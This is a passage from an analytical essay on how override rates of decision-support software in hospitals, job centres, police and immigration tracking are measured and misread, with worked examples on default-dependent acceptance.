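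The doctor disagrees with the software equally often in every row. If the hospital logs requests as well as changes, it can see the three of her requests that the senior doctor refused, but it has no record that she wanted to withhold the drug from four patients. If she had given those four the lowest dose on the menu, the log would show 20 overrides, and anyone reading it would conclude that she wanted lower doses.

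When calculating the override rate, the hospital should exclude cases where the doctor had no way to get what she wanted, but it can only do so if it knows which cases those were.

### Controls that are hard to find

Website pop-ups that ask visitors to accept tracking offer good experimental evidence on hidden controls. *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues, 2020) examined the pop-ups on 680 popular British websites. About half had no button for rejecting all tracking, and only about one in eight let visitors reject everything in as few clicks as it took to accept everything.

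The researchers then tested eight common designs on 40 people. Consent rose by 22 to 23 percentage points when they took the reject button off the first page, and fell by 8 to 20 points when they put more detailed choices there. It made no difference whether the pop-up blocked the website or sat at the edge of the screen.

The experiment had only 40 participants, so the exact size of these effects is uncertain. It also can't distinguish people who didn't realise they could refuse from people who guessed they could but didn't bother to look. An employer would need to know which group people were in, because training helps only the first.

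Hidden controls probably matter less to professionals, who use the same screen every day and can learn where everything is. They should matter most to new staff and for changes that people seldom make. If a control is hard to find, experienced staff should override more often than new staff who see similar cases. This test is rough because experience can also change what people think of the recommendations.

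### The Home Office's tracking reviews

The Home Office's Electronic Monitoring Review Tool could recommend only two of the three outcomes open to officials. It helped them review the GPS tracking of people on immigration bail, who live outside detention while they face deportation. Some wear an ankle tag, and others carry a handheld tracker that vibrates at random several times a day until they scan a fingerprint.

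Hynes and Leslie (2023), in *‘Constantly on edge’*, a report for the legal charity Public Law Project, used freedom-of-information requests to find out how the reviews worked. Official guidance required one every three months, in these steps:

1. The tool took information from Home Office records, including the person's age, time spent on tracking, compliance with bail and risk of harm to the public.
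2. It combined a harm score with the length of any prison sentence to place the person in one of five tiers. Each tier had a suggested number of months on each device.
3. It made a recommendation and filled in information on the form for recording the outcome.
4. An official decided whether to keep the current device, move the person from an ankle tag to a handheld tracker, or end tracking.
5. A manager signed off the review. A proposal to end tracking had to go to a more senior manager.

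The tool could recommend keeping the ankle tag or switching to the handheld tracker, but not ending tracking. An official who thought a person should no longer be tracked had to propose this without a recommendation from the software and get someone more senior to sign off.

Officials completed 1,768 reviews in the 12 weeks to 14 August 2023 and left tracking unchanged in 87% of them. That figure doesn't show how often they accepted the tool's recommendations, because the tool may have recommended a handheld tracker for some people who kept their ankle tags, and officials who moved someone to a handheld tracker may have been following its recommendation.

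Reviews ended tracking in only 0.9% of cases. At that rate, 1,768 reviews would end tracking for about 16 people. The tool could not recommend ending tracking, so each of these decisions was an override. The override rate was therefore at least 0.9%, and could have been much higher.

The 0.9% may reflect the law as well as the missing option. Since August 2021 the Home Secretary has had a duty to track people on immigration bail who are facing deportation. The judgment in *Mark Nelson, R (on the application of) v The Secretary of State* describes two exceptions, for cases where tracking would be impractical or would breach the person's human rights. Officials could not remove a tag just because they thought it was unnecessary.

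The suggested tracking periods also made early release unlikely. Even people in the lowest tier could expect three months on an ankle tag and then 18 months on a handheld tracker. The Home Office introduced handheld trackers in November 2022, so nobody could have completed 18 months on one before May 2024. But the guidance treated the periods as indicative, and a person who fell ill might have had good grounds for release much sooner.

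Home Office officials do not seem to have rushed their reviews the way Cigna's doctors allegedly rushed their denials. The equivalent of 7.57 full-time staff worked only on reviews. If they did all 1,768, each completed about four per working day, which allows nearly two hours per review. That was enough time to read a file, though they could still have deferred to the tool.

Hynes and Leslie estimate that about 7,100 reviews were due between January and July 2023, but officials carried out only 3,657. The delays began before the tool was introduced. An inspection in early 2022, published as the UK government's *An inspection of the global positioning system GPS electronic monitoring*, found too few staff to keep up with the reviews. People whose reviews were overdue stayed on tracking without any official accepting or rejecting a recommendation, so the 0.9% figure excludes them.

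The Home Office could test whether the missing option mattered by comparing reviews from before, during and after its use of the tool, which began making recommendations in November 2022. It would first need to establish when it stopped using the tool. The Home Office has stated that it dropped the tool in August 2023, but its guidance from November 2023 still listed the information that the tool used, and Hynes and Leslie described the tool as in use that December. The comparison would also have to allow for the growing number of people who had completed their suggested periods, because releases should have risen for that reason alone.

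### Asking a supervisor

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child-abuse hotline workers decide which reports to investigate. Software scores each report from 1 to 20, based on the estimated risk that the child will later be removed from home. For the highest scores, the default is an investigation, and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to close the report without one.

For a time, a software fault miscalculated some of the inputs to the scores, so the screen displayed wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with what the workers had seen and decided. Workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

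The hotline workers did much better than the doctors in Biro's experiment, who missed two-thirds of the planted errors in AI-drafted messages. The workers had an advantage because they had heard the caller's account and could look up the family's history. They could therefore judge the risk themselves, which made a badly wrong score easier to notice.

The study is good evidence that requiring supervisor approval does not prevent staff from correcting errors. It can't show how many more errors they would have corrected without that requirement, because there was no similar group of workers who could override the highest scores on their own. The workers were paying some attention to the software, since their decisions changed after the county introduced it.

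Supervisor approval may even make some overrides easier. If a child is hurt after a worker closes a high-risk report, a worker whose supervisor agreed to the closure shares the blame instead of taking it alone. An official who writes an explanation in IPIC, the Home Office tool for prioritising immigration cases, gets no such protection. Asking may take two minutes if the supervisor is nearby and willing to listen, but staff who expect a refusal may stop asking, which would lower the override rate even if the supervisor never refused a request.

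### Polish job centres

Polish clerks were allowed to change a recommendation themselves, but they could also get the result they wanted without appearing to override anything. The table shows the help available under each of the software's three profiles.

| Profile | What help the person could get | Share of unemployed people |
|---|---|---|
| I | Job placement, and a few other services if justified | 2% |
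| II | The widest range, including training and subsidised work | 65% |
| III | No regular employment programmes, and other help that was rarely available | 33% |

The shares come from HIIG's *Profiling von Arbeitslosen* (2018). The software used the answers to 24 questions. Eight came from existing records, such as the person's age and education, and the clerk entered the other 16 during an interview. The software gave each answer up to 8 points, calculated a result and recommended a profile. The clerk had to justify her choice only if she departed from the recommendation.

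Clerks corrected fewer than 4% of profiles. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer*, found that clerks were critical of the software but reluctant to override it, so the low correction rate doesn't mean they agreed with it. Some worked around the software without openly correcting it. A clerk who thought a man needed training could change one of his answers until the software recommended profile II, and then accept the recommendation.

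If clerks openly corrected 3 profiles in 100 and changed answers to get a different result for another 10, the log would record those 10 as acceptances. The recorded override rate would be 3%, although clerks had rejected the software's original result 13 times. Nobody knows how often clerks changed answers this way. HIIG reports that some clerks adjusted the profile to suit the unemployed person's expectations, while others treated it as one part of a broader assessment.

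Clerks had no way to record some other disagreements. The questionnaire allowed only one main reason for registering at the job centre, although the regulation behind it referred to "reasons" in the plural. If someone had registered both to find work and to get free health insurance, the clerk had to choose one, and the software scored that choice. A clerk who later accepted the recommended profile did not necessarily agree with the description of the person on which it was based.

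A more favourable explanation for the few corrections is that the recommendation already contained much of the clerks' judgement, because they supplied two-thirds of the answers. A clerk who considered someone ready for work would have chosen answers that reflected this, so the resulting profile should seldom have surprised her.

It is hard to judge whether clerks should have overridden more profiles, because nobody had a correct profile to compare with the recommended one. A risk score, by contrast, can be shown to be wrong when someone comes to harm. When the ministry developed the formula, it adjusted the scoring to put about 60% of people in profile II and divide the rest equally between the other two. It later changed the target to 70%. It had not estimated people's chances of finding work or tested whether the profiles matched their needs.

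The 2022 article used interviews, documents and statistics to examine why clerks held back. It discusses the policy's ambiguity, electronic surveillance of staff, managers' interpretations of the rules, working conditions and how far individual clerks took responsibility for decisions. *How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025) groups the influences on clerks' oversight into policy, organisation, professionalism and technology.

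This matters for the test proposed earlier, in which an organisation makes rejecting easier and watches the override rate. A job centre could have stopped requiring a written justification and still seen few corrections, because clerks worried about what a manager would think or did not regard the decision as theirs. Few corrections would therefore not show that the clerks agreed with the profiles.

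The ministry also kept the scoring secret until a court ordered disclosure, arguing that unemployed people would manipulate their answers if they knew how they were scored. The secrecy made informed objections harder. The government withdrew the system in 2019, after Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled that a statute should have specified which personal data the software could use. The ruling did not concern how often clerks overrode the software.

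### Changes in one direction

VioGén, the Spanish police program for domestic violence, calculates risk scores from an officer's answers to questions such as whether the attacker used a weapon or has shown controlling behaviour. AlgorithmWatch reports that officers can then raise the score by hand if they think the risk is higher, but does not mention any way to lower it.

If officers can only raise scores, they may leave 95% of them unchanged but agree with fewer than 95%. An officer who thinks 5 scores in 100 are too low and 10 are too high will raise the 5 and leave the 10 unchanged. His override rate will be 5%, although he disagrees with 15% of the scores.

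A one-way rule also prevents officers from overriding the highest score, since they can't raise it further. In principle this could explain some of the 95%, but The Star reports that in November 2024 the program classified about 85% of the women in more than 100,000 active cases as facing little risk. Officers could have raised nearly all of those scores, though they may have thought most of them were right.

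The rule makes sense as a precaution, because an officer who wrongly lowers a score may deprive a woman of protection that would have saved her life. Wrongly raising a score is less serious, but it may lead to unnecessary patrols that leave police less time for other women.

Raising a score can also create more work for the officer or his colleagues, even if the change itself takes only a few seconds. Women with higher scores receive more protection, including regular patrols near their homes and monitoring of the abuser's movements.

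The woman could sometimes give an officer a reason to reconsider her score, but only if she knew it was low. Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* found that only 35% of women knew their scores. A woman who thinks the police have underestimated the danger may not realise there is a score to challenge, so the officer may never hear the information that would have changed his mind.

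## Orders that proceed unless stopped, and alerts that are easily dismissed

Most of the recommendations discussed so far took effect only after someone signed or clicked. Under opt-out execution, the software places an order that goes ahead unless someone cancels it in time. Medication alerts work in almost the opposite way, because the default is the doctor's own order.

### How an automatic order works

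The cancellation rate for automatic orders depends partly on who receives the notice and how long they have to respond. Suppose a doctor opens each patient's chart once a day and would cancel 20% of the orders if she saw them all. With 24 hours to cancel, she sees every notice and cancels 20%. With six hours, she opens only about a quarter of the charts in time and cancels 5%, although her opinion of the orders hasn't changed.

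American researchers have tested automatic orders for palliative care, which relieves the symptoms and stress of serious illness and can be given alongside curative treatment. Courtright, Madden and colleagues (2024) studied these orders in hospitals in *Default palliative care consultation for seriously ill hospitalized patients*, and Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues (2025) studied them in cancer clinics in *Algorithm-Based Palliative Care in Patients With Cancer*. Syfrah lists another hospital trial, in which a prediction of the patient's survival triggers the order.

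| Trial | What triggers the order | Who receives the notice | Time to cancel | If nobody cancels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courtright and colleagues | Age 65 or over, with one of three advanced illnesses | The doctor in charge of the patient | 24 hours | The request goes to the hospital's palliative care team |
| Parikh and colleagues | Advanced lung or digestive cancer, with a high enough score for palliative care need | The clinicians treating the cancer | 48 hours | A nurse phones the patient and offers a visit |
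| Syfrah | A predicted risk of at least 95% of dying within a year | The patient's clinicians | 24 hours | The order becomes active |

### The hospital trial

Courtright and colleagues randomised when each of 11 hospitals, in eight states, switched to automatic orders for palliative care consultations, because it would be unethical to refuse palliative care to half of a group of seriously ill patients. Every hospital began with usual care, in which doctors could order a consultation if they thought of it. The hospitals then switched in steps of about 2.7 months. The researchers could use the hospitals that had not yet switched to account for changes that were happening anyway.

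Scott Halpern, the senior author, described the negotiations on GeriPal, a podcast about the care of older people that Smith co-hosts. He said no hospital would risk spending the whole trial in the usual-care group, so the researchers chose a design in which every hospital eventually got the default.

Patients had to be 65 or older and have advanced lung disease, dementia or kidney failure. Other criteria restricted the trial to the sickest among them. For instance, a patient with lung disease needed to be on oxygen or to have had two hospital stays in the past year. An automatic order then went through these steps:

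1. The software picked out eligible patients from their records, sometimes with help from a nurse.
2. At 2 pm on the patient's second day in hospital, it created an order for a palliative care consultation but left it inactive.
3. For the next 24 hours, an alert appeared when the doctor in charge logged into the chart. It gave the reason the patient qualified and explained how to cancel.
4. At 2 pm on the third day, any order that nobody had cancelled became active.
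5. The palliative care team handled the request as it would any other. According to the PAIR Center's *Randomized Evaluation of Default Access to Palliative Services (REDAPS)*, patients and their families could also decline.

Halpern said that cancelling a consultation took no more effort than ordering one normally does. The trial therefore reversed the default while adding little effort.

Between March 2016 and November 2018 the hospitals enrolled 34,239 patients. The main analysis covered the 24,065 who stayed at least 72 hours, 10,313 of them under the automatic order and 13,752 under usual care. These totals count some people more than once because they returned to hospital, so the main analysis included a little over 15,000 different people.

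| Outcome | Usual care | Automatic order | Adjusted comparison (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received a consultation | 16.6% | 43.9% | Odds ratio 5.17 (4.59 to 5.81) |
| Average time from admission to consultation | 4.6 days | 3.4 days | Not given |
| Median length of stay | About 5 days | About 5 days | 0.53% shorter (3.51% shorter to 2.53% longer) |
| Left hospital with a do-not-resuscitate order | Not given | Not given | Odds ratio 1.40 (1.21 to 1.63) |
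| Left hospital for hospice care | Not given | Not given | Odds ratio 1.30 (1.07 to 1.57) |
| Died in hospital | 4.2% | 4.7% | Odds ratio 0.86 (0.68 to 1.08) |

An odds ratio above 1 means the outcome was more likely under the automatic order. The trial showed no clear effect on deaths in hospital, which were slightly more common under the automatic order before adjustment for differences between the groups and slightly less common after it.

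The researchers chose length of stay as their main outcome because hospitals had justified paying for palliative care teams by the days they expected to save. The default didn't detectably shorten stays, which Penn LDI, the University of Pennsylvania's health economics institute, gives as 4.9 and 5 days. But more patients left for hospice care, which focuses on comfort near the end of life, and more had do-not-resuscitate orders. Halpern considers the rise in hospice care, without a rise in deaths, suggestive evidence that patients got the care they wanted, though the trial didn't measure this directly.

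*A scalable strategy to increase inpatient palliative care* (Raeke, 2024) also reports an estimated 9.6% shorter median stay for patients who received a consultation only because of the automatic order. The researchers couldn't identify these patients individually, because they couldn't know which ones a doctor would have referred anyway, so they inferred the effect from the random timing of the switch.

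The estimated 9.6% reduction in length of stay is less certain than the main results. The default added consultations for about 27 patients in 100. If their stays fell by 9.6% and nobody else's changed, the average reduction would be about 2.6%. That is within the trial's margin of error but well above the 0.53% it found, though the comparison is rough because medians don't combine the way averages do. The estimate also depends on the alert affecting stays only through consultations. A doctor who read the alert might instead have discussed the patient's wishes herself and shortened the stay that way.

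### What fewer than 10% cancellations means

Clinicians cancelled fewer than 10% of the orders the software generated. In Raeke's article for Penn Medicine, lead author Kate Courtright takes this as a sign that clinicians generally found the default acceptable. That seems right, because cancelling was easy and doctors who objected strongly could have cancelled every order.

However, doctors may accept an order that they would not have placed without the default. Under usual care, only 16.6% of patients received a consultation. Some of the others had doctors who didn't think of palliative care or didn't know that the patient met the criteria, and a reminder alone might have persuaded these doctors to order a consultation. The trial had no group of doctors who saw the reminder without an automatic order, so it can't show how many would have ordered one.

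Leaving the order in place also took the doctor almost no effort and could save her work. The PAIR Center describes interviews with 28 hospital doctors about patients with advanced dementia, the group for whom clinicians cancelled least often. Lack of time was a strong reason for wanting a consultation, and some doctors lacked confidence in their own palliative care skills. Doctors in either position may have been glad of the help. But some hospitals equated palliative care with end-of-life care, and some doctors thought the team was too busy. Doctors put off by either belief might never have asked for a consultation, yet had little reason to cancel one already ordered.

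About half of the orders that nobody cancelled never led to a consultation. On the podcast, Smith estimated that of every 100 patients in the default group, 45 saw the palliative care team, 10 had their order cancelled, and the other 45 kept their order but never saw the team. Some of that last group went home or died before the team arrived. For others, the team had no time or gave priority to someone else.

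Orders stood for 90% of patients under the default, while 17% of patients under usual care had consultations. The difference doesn't show that the default changed doctors' decisions for 73 patients in 100, because the first figure counts orders and the second counts consultations that took place. Under usual care too, some doctors presumably ordered consultations that never happened.

The share of patients who had a consultation rose by 27 percentage points, but that rise depended on the whole process, not just the doctors' response. If the palliative care teams had been large enough to see 70 patients in every 100, the rise would have been 53 points with no change in the doctors' behavior. The hospitals could hire more staff, and some did, though Halpern said the additions were small and often temporary. The researchers had expected a rise of about 30 points and never intended the teams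 to see every patient.

The teams also acted as a second check on the orders. Each team handled busy days in its own way, and Courtright said the researchers don't know in detail how the teams chose which patients to see. Doctors who expected the team to choose the neediest patients had less reason to cancel a doubtful order. If a team phoned a doctor and the two agreed to skip a consultation, the order could still have counted as uncancelled.

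### Asking the patient as well

In the cancer trial, clinicians could stop a referral by opting out, but patients had to agree to it. Parikh and colleagues randomly assigned seven community clinics in Tennessee to automatic referrals and eight to usual care. Each Sunday, software looked for eligible patients with appointments in the coming week, and research staff checked their charts. Clinicians at the seven clinics then received a message asking them to reply within 48 hours, with a reason, if they wanted to opt out.

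The clinicians let the referral stand for 265 of 296 patients (89.5%). A nurse offered those 265 patients a visit, and 166 (62.6%) agreed. Within 12 weeks, 130 of the original 296 (43.9%) had completed a visit, compared with 8.3% at the usual-care clinics. The 43.9% is coincidentally the same as the figure in the hospital trial.

A clinician's silence was therefore a poor guide to whether the patient would accept. The clinics could have made visits opt-out for patients too, by booking one for everyone who didn't object. More patients would probably have had appointments, but some of the 99 who didn't agree on the phone might not have turned up.

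Some clinicians clearly did consider the referrals. Their reasons for opting out included that the patient's symptoms were mild (12 patients) and that the patient didn't need palliative care yet (seven). Being asked for a reason may have deterred other clinicians from opting out, as the Home Office's explanation rule may deter its officials.

The referrals had mixed results for patients. Among those who died within 24 weeks, 6.5% at the automatic-referral clinics received cancer drugs in their last two weeks, compared with 16.1% at the other clinics. Quality of life was no better, though only 78 patients completed a follow-up survey at 24 weeks.

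### Warnings about the doctor's own order

O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, reviewed 44 studies of warnings about drugs that may be harmful together. They estimated an average override rate of 79.8%, with individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%. An earlier review of 16 studies, *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024), put the average at 90%. Chance explains almost none of the variation among the earlier review's studies, so neither average is a good guide to the rate at a particular hospital.

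Many of these overrides are sensible. Pharmacists or doctors usually compare the patient's record with published guidelines to judge whether the prescriber had a good reason. According to *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, they approved between 29.4% and 100% of overrides, depending on the study. The range was 63.4% to 100% for allergy alerts and 0% to 95% for drug interaction alerts.

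Prescribers often explain an override by selecting "will monitor" or by noting that the patient has tolerated the drug before. Both can be good reasons, but a doctor who clicks "will monitor" to close the window leaves the same record as one who then orders weekly blood tests. O'Sullivan and colleagues found that such reasons are of little use for judging whether doctors are tired of alerts.

Three studies show how misleading the override rate can be when no one judges whether the overrides were appropriate. The last column is the override rate multiplied by the share of overrides that reviewers considered inappropriate.

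| Study | Type of alert | Override rate | Overrides judged appropriate | Inappropriate overrides per 100 alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* | Mostly doses, in an emergency department in Seoul | 92.9% | 96% | 4 |
| *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* | Drug interactions, in American primary care | 60% | 68.2% | 19 |
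| *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* | Drugs that can harm the kidneys | 78.2% | 29.4% | 55 |

The doctors with the highest override rate made the fewest inappropriate overrides. The figures are rough, partly because the reviewers of the primary care alerts examined only overrides by the 62 prescribers who overrode most. The Seoul researchers also chose alert types that doctors often overrode, and their three reviewers frequently disagreed about whether a doctor's response was appropriate.

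In Seoul, the alerts themselves were the main problem. Park and colleagues considered only 28 of the 382 alerts they examined relevant to the patient. The software applied general rules without considering the patient's condition. For example, it generated 340 warnings about doses of adrenaline, which emergency doctors use when a patient's heart has stopped. *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts* found a similar problem in another system, whose alerts were mostly correct but often irrelevant to the patient.

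The Seoul doctors overrode 96% of the irrelevant alerts and 54% of the relevant ones, so they were not dismissing everything blindly. They responded appropriately to 353 of the 382 alerts, but a doctor who overrode every alert would have been right about 354. As with permission prompts in coding agents, a high overall rate of appropriate responses can hide failures in the few cases that matter.

Hospitals worry about alert fatigue, in which people see so many alerts that they stop paying attention. A high override rate is not enough to diagnose it. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews and found that ten reported override rates but only three reported whether the overrides were appropriate. They suggest looking for a lasting fall in the share of appropriate responses, which could help a hospital distinguish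 doctors who are getting tired from those who have always rejected bad advice.

Clinicians may override warnings less often when the warnings are tailored to the patient. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers warnings about common painkillers for patients whose genes affect how quickly they break down the drugs. Clinicians overrode 882 of 2,361 alerts, or 37%. They overrode 60% of alerts for patients who had used such painkillers before, but only 4% (37 of 949) for patients who had not. The override rate for the same warning can therefore vary widely depending on what the clinician knows about the patient.

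Heavy overriding would be more alarming if good evidence showed that drug-interaction alerts protect patients. Holbrook, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, found only eight suitable studies, with 43,413 patients in total. The alerts had a modest effect on what doctors prescribed, but no significant effect on harmful interactions or deaths. The studies could have missed a real benefit because serious harm was rare. They may also have found little benefit because doctors ignored so many alerts.

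### Making an alert hard to dismiss

If doctors dismiss too many warnings, a hospital can make them harder to dismiss. Penn Medicine distinguishes a soft stop, which only displays a warning, from a hard stop, which blocks the order. A "nearly hard stop" blocks the order unless the clinician confirms, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needs the drug.

Brian Strom and colleagues tested a nearly hard stop in a trial published in 2010. They chose the combination of warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, because patients who take both are much more likely to bleed. Strom called this one of the very few drug interactions that researchers had shown to matter, so irrelevant alerts were less of a problem than in Seoul.

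*Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes a trial of a new alert about combining an antibiotic with another drug. Nearly 2,000 clinicians at two Philadelphia hospitals were randomly assigned to the alert or to the existing arrangement, in which a pharmacist phoned to warn them. The alert told clinicians that the combination was "completely prohibited" unless the patient urgently needed the antibiotic. To go ahead, they had to call the pharmacist or enter that they were preventing a type of pneumonia. They entered that reason for only seven alerts.

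Clinicians dropped 57.2% of the blocked orders, meaning that they didn't order the drug again within ten minutes. In the other group, they dropped 13.5% of the orders that would have triggered the alert. The override rate was therefore about 43% with the nearly hard stop and 86% without it. Both groups received much the same advice, so friction probably explains much of the difference, though a pop-up and a phone call also differ in other ways. The effect was greatest in the first three months and then declined, but the groups still differed at the end.

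The hospitals' ethics board ended the trial after about six months because the alert had delayed or prevented necessary treatment for four of the 52 patients who triggered it. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and a critically ill patient did not receive it as a preventive treatment. Two others missed warfarin, one for a day and the other for three. The researchers found no sign in the records that the delays had caused an infection or a clot.

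At first the board had questioned whether the trial was ethical for patients whose doctors wouldn't get the alert, because it was so sure the alert would work. The trial's main measure of success counted every abandoned order as the desired response, even when the patient needed the drug, so it would not have revealed the problem. Strom and Schinnar concluded that they couldn't tell whether the alert did more good than harm, because they hadn't worked out how many bleeds it prevented.

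Override rates can be high even with a hard stop. At Hokkaido University Hospital in Japan, doctors who wanted to prescribe a prohibited combination had to ask a pharmacist for a password, which changed every day, and then give a reason. *Physicians’ responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides* (Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues, 2015) reports that doctors still overrode 111 of 170 alerts, or 65.3%. None of these overrides could have been a careless click. The researchers found no harm from the combinations in the patients' records, which suggests that many of the overrides were reasonable. The study had no comparison group, so the password may have deterred many other overrides.

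The hospital's computer logged 1,449 alerts, which the researchers reduced to 170 by counting repeated alerts for the same doctor, patient and drugs once. Some doctors cancelled an order by mistake because they didn't know about the password, while others cancelled it to think and then ordered the same drugs again.

### Comparing the two arrangements

Clinicians cancelled fewer than 10% of automatic palliative care orders, but they typically dismiss about 80% or 90% of drug-interaction alerts. The default probably explains some of this gap, but it doesn't explain all of it.

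Letting a palliative care order stand takes a doctor much less work than following a drug warning. The order hands part of her work to a specialist team, while the warning may require her to find another drug and check that it is safe. The warning also contradicts a decision she has just made, whereas the order adds something she may not have considered. Following a mistaken drug warning may leave the patient without treatment, while accepting an unneeded palliative care order leads to an unnecessary conversation with the specialist team.

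The advice also differed in quality and quantity. Expert guidelines recommended palliative care for the kinds of patients in the hospital trial, while only 7% of the sampled alerts in Seoul were relevant. The Seoul software produced 39,286 alerts in less than a year, about one for every ten medication orders, in a department with around 35 doctors. Doctors in the palliative care trial had one order to consider for each eligible hospital stay. They might have cancelled far more consultations if the software had proposed one for every tenth prescription.

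Comparisons within a single setting avoid most of these differences. The automatic order raised palliative care consultations by 27 percentage points, and the nearly hard stop cut overrides by about 44 points. But the hospitals in the palliative care trial introduced a reminder along with the default, so that comparison doesn't isolate the default's effect.

A trial at nine MedStar hospitals in and around Washington should show whether doctors who leave an automatic order in place agree with it or would not have ordered it themselves. According to Tundra Space's *Nudging Effective and Equitable Delivery of Specialty Palliative Care*, one version of the trial's alert shows clinicians a patient's unmet needs and leaves them to order a consultation. The other shows the same information but places the order unless they cancel it. The trial began in August 2025, aims to include 18,000 patients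 and should finish in February 2029. If both versions lead to similar numbers of consultations, most doctors who leave the automatic order in place probably agree with it once they have the information. If the automatic version leads to many more, doctors would not have requested a large share of those uncancelled consultations themselves.

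## Measuring how much acceptance is agreement

Other organisations can measure how much of their users' acceptance is agreement by running a trial like MedStar's, but with a default in both groups. The software would preselect the recommended option in some cases and the alternative in the rest.

### Switching the default at random

Suppose a hospital's software recommends 250 mg of an antibiotic instead of the usual 500 mg. The hospital pre-fills the dose box with 250 mg for a random half of these orders and 500 mg for the other half. The recommendation of 250 mg appears beside the box every time. For simplicity, assume that each doctor has one order and considers only these two doses.

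Let a₁ be the share of doctors who order 250 mg when it is the default, and a₀ the share who order it when 500 mg is the default. Assume that no doctor would order 250 mg only when 500 mg is the default. A doctor who changes 500 to 250 would then also have left 250 in place, so a₀ is the share who accept the recommendation either way. By the same reasoning, 1 − a₁ is the share who reject it either way. The remaining share, a₁ − a₀, are default-followers, whose patients get whichever dose the hospital set as the default.

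If a₁ is 0.95 and a₀ is 0.60, the doctors divide as follows.

| Group | Formula | Doctors in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the recommendation under either default | a₀ | 60 |
| Default-followers | a₁ − a₀ | 35 |
| Reject the recommendation under either default | 1 − a₁ | 5 |

When 250 mg is the default, the override rate is 5%, but 35 of the 95 acceptances (37%) depend on the default. If a₀ were 0.94 at another hospital with the same override rate, only about 1% of acceptances would depend on the default. Neither hospital could tell from its ordinary records what share of its acceptances depended on the default.

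An acceptance that depends on the default may still reflect agreement, because a default-follower may prefer 250 mg but not strongly enough to retype the dose when the default is 500 mg. True agreement is 60% if all the default-followers would rather order 500, and 95% if they would all rather order 250. Without more information, the hospital knows only that true agreement is between 60% and 95%.

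The hospital can get a single figure by assuming that default-followers have the same preferences as everyone else. Of the 65 doctors who made the same choice under either default, 60 chose the recommended dose. The estimate of agreement is therefore a₀ / (a₀ + 1 − a₁), or 0.60 / 0.65, about 92%. On this assumption, about 8% of doctors disagree with the software, which is not far from the 5% override rate even though the default determines more than a third of acceptances.

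The experiment requires the hospital to pre-fill a higher dose than its own software recommends. The hospital could restrict the test to patients for whom either dose is defensible, but the result would then apply only to them. The palliative care trial did not have this problem because its alternative default was the care patients were already getting.

### What the calculation assumes

Goldin and Reck derived these formulas in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (2018; published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2020). The formulas apply to any choice between two options that depends on how the options are presented. The method rests on four assumptions, some of which are less plausible for decision-support software.

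The two groups have to be comparable, and random assignment makes them so. A hospital that compares this year's orders with last year's has to assume that nothing else that affects orders changed.

The default must also not change people's preferences. Goldin and Reck tested their method on pension enrolment, where they thought this assumption was reasonable. If employees had taken the automatic contribution rate as advice, those hired under the old rules should have moved towards it, but they didn't. A doctor is more likely to take a pre-filled dose as advice from the hospital's pharmacists. She may then sincerely prefer 250 mg when the default is 250 mg and 500 mg when it is 500 mg, so the experiment has no single preference to measure. The hospital could tell its doctors that a computer is choosing the pre-filled dose at random, but this might also make them check more carefully than usual.

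Goldin and Reck also assume that people who choose the same option under both defaults actually prefer it. Their method removes only the mistakes that the default causes. A doctor who misreads the blood test will make the same mistake on either screen, and the calculation will count her mistaken choice as her actual preference.

Finally, we have to assume that nobody rejects an option because it is the default. Some doctors might do this if they suspect that the hospital pre-fills whatever is cheapest. In the example, all 5 doctors who rejected 250 mg could have done so for this reason. There would then be 5 similar doctors among the 60 who changed 500 to 250, leaving only 55 who would choose 250 under either default. Without this assumption, agreement could be anywhere from 55% to 100%.

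### Whether default-followers resemble everyone else

The estimate of 92% depends on a further assumption, which Goldin and Reck expect to fail in many settings. They consider two possible reasons why some people follow defaults and others don't.

One possibility is that people differ in lasting ways, such as experience or education. Default-followers then resemble the rest only if those traits are unrelated to which option people prefer. If junior doctors tend to leave defaults alone and also tend to favour lower doses, the estimate will be too low.

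The other explanation is that people make the effort to choose only when the choice matters enough to them. The estimate then holds only if those who prefer one option care about it roughly as much as those who prefer the other. Suppose the doctors who want 500 mg fear that the patient could die of the infection, while those who want 250 mg see it as slightly safer. Nearly all the doctors who want 500 mg will override the software, so most of those who accept the default will mildly prefer 250 mg, and agreement will be above 92%. If the doctors who want 250 mg are the ones who feel strongly, agreement will be below 92%.

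Goldin and Reck used data from the company that Madrian and Shea studied. Under opt-in, 49.1% of new employees joined the pension plan, compared with 85.9% under opt-out. About 63% would therefore have made the same choice under either rule, and 77.7% of those preferred to join. But the groups most likely to follow the default, particularly low-paid employees, seemed less keen to join.

| Assumption about default-followers | Default-followers who prefer to join | All employees who prefer to join |
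|---|---|---|
| None | 0% to 100% | 49% to 86% |
| Same preferences as everyone else | 78% | 78% |
| Same preferences as others of the same pay, age, sex and race | 71% | 75% |
| Within those groups, people follow the default because they have little at stake | 56% | 69% |

The estimated overall share of employees who prefer to join varies by nine percentage points depending on the assumption, but it is a majority in every version that gives a single estimate. A hospital could make the same adjustment by calculating separately for each specialty and level of seniority.

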